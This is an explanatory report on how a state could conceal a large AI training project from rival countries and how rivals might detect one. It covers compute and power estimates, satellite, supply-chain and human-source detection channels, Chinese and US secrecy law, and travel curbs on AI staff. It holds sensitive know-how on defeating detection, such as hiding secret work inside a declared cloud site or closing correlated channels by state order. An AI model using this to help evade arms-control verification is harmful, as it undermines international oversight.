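# What state backing adds to the concealment of AI development from rival countries

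## How would one country notice another's large AI project?

A covert AI project is one whose existence, purpose or progress a state tries to hide from rival countries. Governments have begun to treat the most capable AI systems as a matter of national power, so they have reasons to watch each other's work and to hide some of their own. State backing means a government's active support for a project through its laws, land, companies and security services. It provides ways of hiding a project that a private company lacks. A government can classify the work, build on a military base, take electricity from a utility it owns, buy chips from a factory it finances and keep reporters away. China is the main case because its state has so many of these means. The United States and the secret weapons programmes of the last century serve as comparisons.

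How much these means help depends on how outsiders would find such a project. The outsider may be a foreign intelligence service or an independent analyst with commercial satellite images. A detection channel is any one way that either could learn of the project.

### What a large training run needs

Developers produce a frontier model, one near the limit of current ability, in a training run. Thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Analysts measure the size of a run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps the chips carry out. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

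A simple product links chips to FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest training runs as of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. One H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would then perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A hundred thousand would take about three days.

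Electricity demand also rises with the number of chips. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and cooling and other losses can bring that to about 1.5. A site with 100,000 H100s therefore draws roughly 130 to 150 megawatts (MW), somewhat more than 100,000 average American homes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a lower, round figure of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents.

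All of this leaves traces. The chips come from a narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An order for tens of thousands of chips goes through only a few companies and leaves invoices, bank transfers and customs entries. Once running, the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a 130 MW site has to shed about 130 MW of heat, and its cooling plant most clearly distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings. Analysts use the term "signature" for a physical trace that distinguishes one type of facility from others. Electricity demand is another signature, because a data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat, while demand at most commercial buildings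 rises and falls with the working day.

A country could also learn of a rival's project through the people working on it. Any of them could talk, and an intelligence service could try to recruit them or read their messages. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors whom developers publicly credit for three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The counts probably omit the crews who build and maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems able to do engineering work could reduce the number of people involved, though managers and maintenance staff might remain.

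Training data and algorithms leave far less for an outsider to find. Partly for this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposals on chips, which are physical objects and so easier to control and check.

### The channels, and whose consent each one needs

Research on detection grew out of the question of how countries could check that others were keeping to an agreement on AI. Wasil and colleagues gathered ten methods and sorted them by the cooperation each requires. Five are national technical means, an arms control term for methods a state can use without the observed state's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, analysis of customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which the inspected state must allow. The last two, chips that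 report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, require chipmakers to follow rules.

Baker and colleagues regrouped the methods of detecting violations into six "layers", each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. Three are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power draw. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which all rely on people. Baker and colleagues include satellite images, open sources and information from suppliers only as supplements because they consider these methods too narrow or too easy to get around. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined what an observer needs before using each method to find hidden sites. Satellites require nobody's permission, aircraft require access to the airspace, and power monitoring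 requires the utility's help. The requirements for the other methods can be inferred from how they work.

| Channel | What it can pick up | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, visual and infrared | Construction, cooling equipment, heat | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same exterior, in finer detail and from the side | The state that controls the airspace |
| Power records | Large, steady electricity demand | The utility, unless a spy obtains the data |
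| Signals and cyber intelligence | Network traffic, messages, internal files | Nobody's, but the observer needs a way in |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Whoever controls the land nearby, unless agents place them secretly |
| Customs records | Shipments of chips and equipment | The customs authority that holds them, which may be the exporting country's |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments for hardware | The banks involved, or the governments that regulate them |
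| Supplier records | Orders for chips and data-centre components | The supplier, which may be foreign |
| Open sources | Permits, company documents, news, social media posts | Nobody's to read, but someone must be free to publish |
| Whistleblowers and informants | Anything an insider knows | The insider's |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts, accidental disclosures | The inspected state's |
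| On-site inspections | Number of chips, activity logs, factory output | The inspected state's |
| Taps and sensors attached to chips | What the chips are computing, in varying detail | The inspected state's and the operator's |
| Location tracking and reporting built into chips | Where chips are, whether someone misuses them | The chipmakers', and that of the states that set rules for them |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods a state can use alone, since spies could steal grid data or place measuring devices on the network. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the utility's cooperation as a condition. Both are right about the case they consider, but stolen records are scarcer and harder to trust than records supplied every month by law, and against a hostile state only stolen records are available. Whistleblowing is similarly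 hard to classify. A foreign government can promise insiders money and protection without anyone's permission, but regular in-person meetings, which Baker and colleagues consider important if employers are suppressing reports, depend on the observed state's cooperation.

Ground sensors can help with underground sites, where cameras fail, but someone has to place them near a building already under suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore class them as a tool for confirming a lead, not for searching a country. Signals intelligence is also limited, because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site and only modest, occasional traffic crosses the outside network. An operator can remove even that traffic by disconnecting the training network from the internet.

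### Existence, purpose and progress

An observer may not know whether a site exists, what it is for, or how far the work there has progressed. The channels for detecting a project reveal some of these much better than others.

The easiest thing to establish is that a large site exists, because it occupies land, draws power and gives off heat. Satellites do much of the detection, at least for sites above a certain size. It is harder to establish what a site is for, and Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" between locating a data centre and determining how its operator uses it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a flat 10 MW load could belong to an AI cluster, a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter, a paper mill or a chip factory. Even when an observer is sure that a building holds AI chips, they could be answering customers' questions, forecasting weather or training a military model, and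 the building would look the same from above. Detailed readings of power draw can help distinguish training a model from running one, but someone has to take them at the site, and they reveal little about what kind of model it is.

Progress is the hardest thing for an outsider to measure. Someone who knows the number of chips and the date they were switched on can use the product given earlier to calculate the maximum FLOP the project could have used so far. Someone who knows the power but not the number of chips can divide it by about 1.4 kilowatts to get a rough count of H100-equivalents for the same calculation. Wasil and colleagues propose a similar conversion from energy to FLOP, but caution that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The maximum also doesn't show whether the chips ran at full use, whether the run succeeded, or whether better algorithms got more ability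 out of the same number of operations. Testing a country's public AI products doesn't answer these questions either, because a secret model would not be among them.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar view in their work on treaty design. They argue that states acting alone can roughly track a rival's investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn in detail what the rival computes. An outside observer therefore depends heavily on human sources and stolen files to learn a project's purpose and progress.

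A state can run a secret AI programme inside a large data centre that it has publicly announced, describing the site as a commercial cloud facility and hiding only the work done there. This is far cheaper than active concealment, which means deliberately suppressing or disguising signatures and records. It also keeps the secret from being exposed by the detection method that rivals can use without anyone's permission. However, rivals still know where the chips are and roughly how many there are.

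### A firm hiding from its government, a state hiding from a rival

Baker and colleagues use "Prover" for whoever has to demonstrate compliance. Whether the Prover is a private institution or a government makes little difference to the design of monitoring hardware, but a very large difference to concealment.

A government has many ways to detect a big cluster that a company is trying to hide in its territory. It issues the building permit, regulates the utility, runs the customs service and can send inspectors. It can also require banks to report odd payments and protect employees who come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite American precedents for whistleblowing and financial intelligence. Under a programme the US securities regulator set up in 2010, insiders can receive 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In a 2016 case, three insiders exposed the misuse of customer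 funds at the brokerage Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. US banks also report suspicious transactions, and one such report helped uncover an international bribery scheme. These systems work because the government has legal power over the bank, the firm and the employee.

A rival state has no such power across a border, so the analogy does not hold. When a state hides a project, its own regulators help hide it. Every channel in the table that needs local consent then depends on that state's permission: the airspace, the land around the site, the domestic banks, the permits, the interviews, the inspections, and the power records too if the state owns or commands the utility. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can deny overflight, so aerial surveillance is weakest against the kind of actor most likely to run a large hidden facility.

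State control also makes an observer's channels less able to back each other up. Suppose an observer has three independent channels, each with an even chance of exposing a site. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13%. Proposals for verification rely on this reasoning. Wasil and colleagues, for example, compare the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. But the calculation holds only if the channels fail for unrelated reasons. A company has to deceive the utility, the permit office and the bank separately, whereas a state can instruct all three. If one government controls every channel, a single decision can close them together, and the chance of missing the site rises towards the 50% for a single channel, or higher if the decision is effective.

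State backing does not make every part of concealment easier, though. Foreign satellites can photograph a site without the state's permission, and foreign chipmakers and customs offices keep records it doesn't control. The state also faces a stronger opponent, since a major intelligence service has tools and patience that a domestic regulator usually lacks. Hiding a project also involves more people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre built underwater to escape satellite cameras. Few companies have experience with such construction, so the builder would probably have to bring one of them in, and its staff would become potential sources. A government, unlike a company, can threaten its citizens with prison for talking, but each added ministry, contractor and security unit increases the number of people who know something about the project.

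### Why rivals want to know

The most obvious reason to look for another country's AI project is to check compliance with an agreement. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because acting alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Enforcing a cap on the FLOP used in training runs requires evidence about a project's purpose and progress, which is the hardest kind to get by observing from outside. Wasil and colleagues say a useful detection method gives warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, so identifying a site two years late may be of little use.

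Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tried, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat works only if the rival can locate the project before it is finished. It would therefore do much less to deter a state that could hide a sufficiently large project, which is the most dangerous case. A government might also misjudge the purpose of an ordinary commercial site and act against it. Harack (2026) argues more broadly in *AI Verification* that deterrence, assurance and arms control all depend on credible information, such as evidence that a rival is not turning civilian AI resources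 to military use.

Even with no agreement and no threats, governments decide how fast to move based on what they believe about rivals. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter AI rules, as each government tried not to fall behind the other. A government that overestimates a rival's hidden programme may drop safeguards to match progress the rival has not made, while one that underestimates it may be taken by surprise. Successful secrecy can therefore hurt the state that practises it if rivals assume the worst.

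The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but so far neither has shown any sign that it will let the other inspect its AI work. After a state visit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House and Chinese State Council wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commits them to exchanging views and setting up the channel, but does not mention inspections or exchanges of data. In November, President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep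 humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side has explained how that would work in practice. The promise would also be unusually hard to check, since it concerns how officers use software rather than how many chips a country owns.

Neither meeting has produced public verification terms. Researchers are further along than the diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by Chinese and Western scholars four days after Bessent's statement, examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification. For now, analysts in each country have to learn about the other's projects without the inspections, interviews and monitoring devices that only the other government could allow.

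## What does classified status hide, and what still leaks?

Classification is the legal system that lets a government punish people for disclosing its secrets. It restricts what they say, write, carry and publish. This helps conceal a project's purpose and progress, which a rival learns mostly from people and documents, but it does not hide the site from satellites.

### How classification works

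Information becomes classified when an official with the authority to classify it decides that its disclosure would harm national security. The official assigns it a level that determines who may handle it and how. Anyone who needs the information must then obtain a clearance, for which investigators look into the person's finances, past, and foreign contacts. Many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, and some would fail the investigation or refuse it, so a classified AI project has fewer people to choose from than the open companies it competes with.

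Even among people with the same clearance, managers give each person only the information the job requires, a practice known as need-to-know. Technicians who replace failed chips could know how many chips a site holds but not what those chips compute, and staff who clean training data might know neither. A single informant can then give away only a small part of the project.

AI work may be harder to divide than older kinds of secret work. Engineers can design the parts of an aircraft in separate buildings, but a trained model is a single set of files, and anyone allowed to query it can learn much of what it can do. The researchers who plan a training run also need to know about the chips, the data and earlier results, so at least a few people on any such project will probably know nearly everything a foreign intelligence service wants to know.

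Staff sign agreements not to disclose what they learn, and can be imprisoned for breaking them. Reviewers read papers and talks before publication. Recruiters leave the project's name out of advertisements or approach candidates privately. Some staff may have a cover employer, an organisation whose public business differs from the work they really do. In the early 1970s, the CIA hid its attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine behind a supposed seabed-mining project run by a company belonging to the businessman Howard Hughes. Cover should be easier to arrange for AI because a large commercial industry already employs people with the same skills, so an engineer can claim to work on cloud software without giving neighbours or former classmates reason for suspicion.

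### Secrecy law in China and the United States

The main Chinese text is the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a revision that took effect on 1 May 2024. It defines state secrets as matters that are vital to national security and interests and that only a limited number of people may know for a given time. Article 13 lists the subjects covered, including science and technology and economic and social development, and lets the national secrecy department add others. The law sets three levels of secrecy. Article 5 requires companies and all citizens, as well as officials, to guard secrets.

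NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows how China's secrecy law restricts staff who handle secrets. Under Article 45, they need approval to leave the country, and the authorities must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. Under Article 46, anyone who leaves a secret post enters a waiting period with limits on new employment. The 2024 revision added limits on foreign travel during that period and made explicit that the duty of secrecy continues after it ends. Article 57 penalises staff who mention secrets in private correspondence or connect classified equipment to the internet without the required protection. The law leaves serious cases to China's criminal code, under which giving state secrets to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and life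 imprisonment or death in the gravest cases.

Private companies can take on classified work, but some kinds require an official secrecy qualification, which the authorities can suspend or revoke. Article 64 also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some harm if released. A local office could use this category to withhold records about an unclassified data centre.

Classification also creates records that can leak. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) reports that bodies with the power to classify must now keep a list of their state secrets. The list helps the government control its secrets, but a spy who obtained it would learn which projects to look for.

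The *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) covers people who seek information as well as those who give it. Its definition of espionage includes enticing, coercing or bribing a state employee to defect. It also extends beyond state secrets to other documents, data, materials and items that concern national security. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned in a bulletin that the law leaves these terms undefined, which creates legal risk for foreign companies, journalists, academics and researchers. An analyst in China who asks a supplier about an unclassified AI cluster could therefore be at risk.

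American law has a similar structure but a narrower reach. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, also sets three classification levels, based on the damage that disclosure could cause. It applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and it bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. To make a private laboratory's work secret, the government would normally need a contract with the laboratory or a more specific power, such as its authority to order secrecy for certain patent applications.

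The United States protects its most sensitive work with special access programmes, which add tighter rules and shorter access lists to an ordinary clearance. Only a few senior officials may create one. The existence of an "unacknowledged" programme is itself classified. The Defense Department can also waive normal reporting for a programme and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each congressional defence committee. Under the Espionage Act, unauthorised disclosure carries up to ten years in prison, and passing defence information to a foreign government carries up to life or, in some circumstances, death.

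On paper, both countries can hide a project's existence as well as its contents. China's advantage is that its laws can also deter people from discussing or asking about things related to a secret project that no official has classified.

### Whistleblowers, defectors and agents

American staff can lawfully take complaints about classified work to an inspector general or, by set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. Such complaints help a Chinese analyst only if the story reaches the press, as it did when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked surveillance files in 2013. In China, Article 47 of the secrecy law requires any citizen who discovers a leak to take remedial action and report it, so a colleague who stayed quiet would also be breaking the law. Public whistleblowing about a classified Chinese project is therefore nearly impossible, while in the United States it remains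 possible but is less likely than at an ordinary company.

Defectors are more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a brief report, because officers can question them for months and check their answers. They have helped expose secret weapons programmes. But a defector has to get out of the country, and China's exit approvals and waiting periods exist partly to prevent this. Someone who leaves lawfully after the waiting period may know little of current use, because knowledge of an AI project's progress goes out of date quickly, whereas details of a warhead design can stay valuable for decades. China has made defectors a much weaker source, but it cannot prevent defection by people who are already abroad or who get permission for a trip and do not return.

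An insider recruited as an agent can report on work while it is still going on. The best-known evidence on how such agents fare in China is a 2017 New York Times investigation, which other outlets summarised. According to Axios' *China killed or imprisoned CIA sources to stop US spying* (2017), China killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 sources over about two years from late 2010, killing at least a dozen. Three former officials told the New York Times that one man was shot in front of colleagues in the courtyard of a government building. The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants* reports that the losses crippled American intelligence-gathering in China for years. All these figures come from American officials, most or all anonymous, and the CIA has published no account to check them against.

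Investigators disagreed about the cause. According to DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017), some suspected a traitor inside the agency and others thought China had hacked the system the CIA used to communicate with its agents. Still others blamed careless spying. The FBI later arrested Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer. Goldman's *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* reports that Lee had been at the centre of the hunt for a traitor. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence information to China and was sentenced to 19 years in prison, but the case did not publicly settle who or what had exposed the agents.

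The episode suggests that recruiting agents in China has become harder and is very dangerous for the agents, but remains possible. It is often taken as proof that China is nearly impossible to spy on, which goes too far. Before 2010 the CIA had recruited a substantial number of people there, despite a secrecy law that dates from 1988. The two leading explanations for their exposure involve failures on the American side, rather than clearance checks or watchful colleagues at the agents' workplaces. Successfully spying on the agency that runs an agent may therefore do more to stop the agent than strict rules inside a secret project. The CIA is still trying to recruit Chinese officials, and in May 2025 it released videos in Mandarin inviting them to make contact.

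### Travel limits on AI staff

Conferences abroad give foreign scientists and intelligence officers a chance to talk to Chinese researchers. The Chinese government has been limiting such contact in stages, most of which became public through anonymous sources. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not banned the trips. Some engineers at private firms already had to report their travel plans.

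In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg report, says officials compile a list based on each person's importance to the country, not only on seniority or employer. Such limits had long applied to nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, but extending them to private companies was unusual. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that top researchers have been asked to hand over their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

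By late September the limits had reached some families. *怕都跑去美國* (黃, 2026), a summary of a further Bloomberg report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, described a requirement for the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips. The rule is not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list. It could still deter defection considerably, since a researcher whose family must stay behind has a strong reason to come home.

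The approvals that Bloomberg described do not seem to rest on State Council Order No. 841, a published regulation on entering and leaving China that took effect on 15 September 2026. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, explain that the order allows central authorities to stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and may thereby endanger industrial or technological security. It does not allow a ban based solely on someone's occupation or employer. The approvals may instead rest on the exit rule in the secrecy law or on informal pressure. The reports do not establish whether the government has formally designated these researchers as people who handle state secrets.

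Order 841 may still affect what people say while abroad. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) points to a provision that lets authorities bar returning citizens from leaving again for six months to three years if they engaged in illegal activities overseas that endangered national security. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told the news agency AFP that such terms are easy to define vaguely and adjust (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Chong added that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only once there are cases. A researcher deciding whether to have dinner with a foreign colleague is also uncertain how it will be used.

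A rival can hardly rely on conference travel to learn from people on the approval list, but it can still meet an unknown and probably much larger number of other AI staff that way. The reports don't link the limits to a hidden project. Bloomberg's sources describe a policy against technology leaks, which followed official alarm over Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. The policy may also create some new sources, because engineers with global ambitions may decide to leave earlier in their careers, according to ThePrint's text. They would know the people and working habits of the Chinese industry, though not what it did after they left.

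### What job advertisements and papers reveal

Companies reveal a good deal about themselves when they hire. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, June 2026) examines advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba to see what an outsider could learn about chips, data centres and strategy. It was written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

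ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its models who had experience with CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips. This showed that the company still ran models on those chips. Another advertisement listed experience with chips from the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon as preferred. Z.ai boasted in an advertisement that it had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. Advertisements also showed that MiniMax was building its own data centres, that Moonshot was combining rented computing power with its own, and that DeepSeek was hiring for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. The DeepSeek advertisement gives a satellite analyst a region to search, and it stands out because 93% of the advertisements that stated a location listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai.

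Wu and colleagues found no figures for how much computing power the companies had or how they divided it up, and nothing on whether they rented chips abroad. Their best guess is that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to train large ones. So even companies under no secrecy order revealed the type and sometimes the location of their equipment, but not how much they had or how their training runs were progressing.

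A classified project can hide most of its hiring. It can recruit through universities, transfer staff from existing firms or advertise under a cover employer's name, so job advertisements would reveal almost nothing about its core researchers. Hiring for support work is harder to hide. A large site also needs electricians, cooling engineers and guards, often supplied by contractors who may have to advertise locally. Those advertisements would not mention AI, but a burst of hiring for high-voltage and cooling work in a remote county could still lead an analyst to check satellite images of the area.

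Classification stops a project from publishing its results, and reviewers can remove revealing details from related work, but papers the researchers published before they joined remain public. Those papers show a foreign intelligence service who knows how to coordinate thousands of chips or recover a failing training run, and therefore whom to watch. This is most useful when some of those people stop publishing, because they may have joined a classified project.

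### When silence is a clue

The classic case is Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who in 1940 discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. A short report appeared in the American journal *Physical Review*. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, because American journals had stopped publishing new work on fission. The field's leading physicists were also missing from the journals. He concluded that the United States had made the subject secret because it was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

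Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940, and the work grew into the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941, so it is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter added to what Moscow knew. But he had inferred the existence and purpose of a secret programme solely from what was missing from published journals.

How much an analyst should infer from silence depends on how likely the silence would be without any secret project. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, expresses this in odds:

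odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if there is a secret project ÷ chance of silence if there is not)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a secret project exists, and that a real project would silence the leading researchers 90% of the time. If they would otherwise fall silent only 5% of the time, silence is 18 times as likely with a project as without one, and observing it raises the analyst's estimate to about 67%. If they would fall silent 60% of the time anyway, silence is only 1.5 times as likely with a project, and the estimate rises only to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but the first case resembles physics in 1940, when scientists published almost automatically, and the second is closer to AI today.

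AI companies routinely withhold results for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training method, citing both competition and safety. Missing details from an American laboratory are therefore almost no evidence of a government programme. Silence might be stronger evidence in China, where a sudden stop would be noticeable because several leading companies publish detailed papers and release their models for anyone to download. But a stop could still have an innocent explanation, since Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models private.

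Missing researchers are a better clue to classified work than missing results. A well-known researcher who leaves one AI company usually turns up at another, or founds a start-up and looks for investors. If a dozen specialists in very large training runs stopped publishing in the same year and none reappeared with a new employer or product, commercial secrecy would be a much weaker explanation. A government could weaken this clue by recruiting people unknown abroad. Hiring such people would not look unusual in China, where the companies that Wu and colleagues studied asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American laboratories. The travel limits also weaken the clue, because many commercial researchers now need permission to go abroad, so a missed conference no longer suggests secret work.

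Flyorov's method therefore still works for AI, but weakly. It can direct attention to a group of people or an institute, but it doesn't show where a programme is or how large it is. An analyst who treats every quiet laboratory as a secret programme will raise many false alarms.

### Does AI make human sources more important?

If classification closes or weakens so many channels, the value of each remaining source should rise. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that AI will raise it further because AI makes technical spying cheap for everyone, fills electronic channels with convincing falsehoods, and may make electronic messages unsafe. The article, published in March 2026 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, gives the personal views of a RAND researcher who served in the agency from 2008 to 2014.

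Mulligan compares espionage with cheap technical tools to betting on horses, where bettors compete only with one another and a statistical model that everyone owns gives nobody an edge. The comparison fits the search for hidden data centres less well than it fits espionage generally, because a satellite image is just as useful to an analyst if ten other governments have it. Mulligan is more persuasive about information that technical methods cannot reach, such as leaders' intentions and files on computers with no outside connection. A covert AI project would probably keep its most important records on such computers, so an insider would remain valuable however cheap satellite images become.

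Falsehoods are a more direct problem. Mulligan imagines a government that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value, making interception useless or misleading. An agent who knows which calls took place could identify the real ones. But dishonest agents can use the same tools. Mulligan warns that an official with a plausible title who wants extra income could use a language model to invent a steady supply of reports, with documents to match. A foreign service with only one source in a secret AI project would have little to check those reports against, and might persuade its own government that a rival is far ahead.

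The CIA's losses in China give the argument about communication some weight, since one theory blames a hacked messaging system. Mulligan expects a return to older methods such as the dead drop, in which one person leaves an item for another to collect later. But AI also helps the people hunting for spies. Cameras, face recognition and small drones can follow a suspected officer continuously, and software can search months of recordings for two people who keep passing the same spot. Mulligan answers that no security service can investigate every paper cup dropped in a city. But a service can still check those dropped by suspected intelligence officers, so officers will depend more on keeping their identities secret.

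AI workers may also have motives that other potential agents lack. Mulligan believes that many are uneasy about what they are building, and that some would be unmoved by an appeal to help one country beat another. They might respond to the argument that a particular government would develop AI more carefully. Secrecy laws don't remove that motive, although they increase the penalties for acting on it.

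Mulligan's claim is about the value of one additional source, which Mulligan accepts could rise while the total supply of human intelligence falls. For an observer trying to detect a covert project, the supply matters just as much. A state that controls the cameras, the exits and the hiring can keep sources scarce however much a rival would pay for them. Baker and colleagues think AI could lead to smaller staffs, which would make sources scarcer still and leave the security service fewer people to watch.

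## Can a military site keep a data centre from being recognised?

Putting a data centre on a military base keeps out building inspectors, pilots of light aircraft and almost everyone else who might look at it, but secrecy law does little against satellites. How much the base helps conceal the data centre depends on how much analysts learn from satellites and how much they learn from people and documents on the ground.

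### What analysts look for

Most of this work uses ordinary daylight photographs. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 have ten-metre pixels, which are enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how it studies AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup diesel generators alongside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a plain rectangular building, but cables still run out of that building.

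The cooling equipment is the most useful of these because its size depends on how much heat the computers produce. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans, while cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few very large ones. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how cooling capacity varies with the number and width of the fans and the floor space of the unit. It then estimates IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment itself:

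IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From this, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with other figures, they were between 77% and 118% of those figures, but it had tuned the model partly on the same figures. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that four in five estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Analysts first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building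 of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outside fans, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Satellite images show construction particularly well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, through clearing, foundations, steel frame and roof. The developer, Khazna, said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. An analyst can therefore use satellite images to catch a false official statement, at least about a known site. An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows only storage units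 and two fenced yards, with nothing to indicate a data centre.

The second case study covers Colossus, a large AI site in Memphis, Tennessee, where analysts could see three substations. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one, and the analysts inferred a similar capacity for another of about the same size. The utility's later figures roughly confirmed this. An estimate based on cooling gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. In both case studies, local documents made the images much more informative.

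Infrared cameras can add evidence that a building is in use. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported health and air quality team, tried free thermal images from the Landsat 8 satellite on a data centre in Atlanta. Each thermal pixel is about 100 metres across, so a small data hall would fill only a fraction of one. Commercial cameras are much sharper. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images, published one at 3.5-metre resolution that shows the cooling systems and substations of a working site in Rockdale, Texas. That site mines bitcoin, so a thermal image is better evidence that a site is in use than of what it is used for.

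### How small a site can images reveal?

Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier, a program that identifies data centres in satellite images, provides the most direct public test. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

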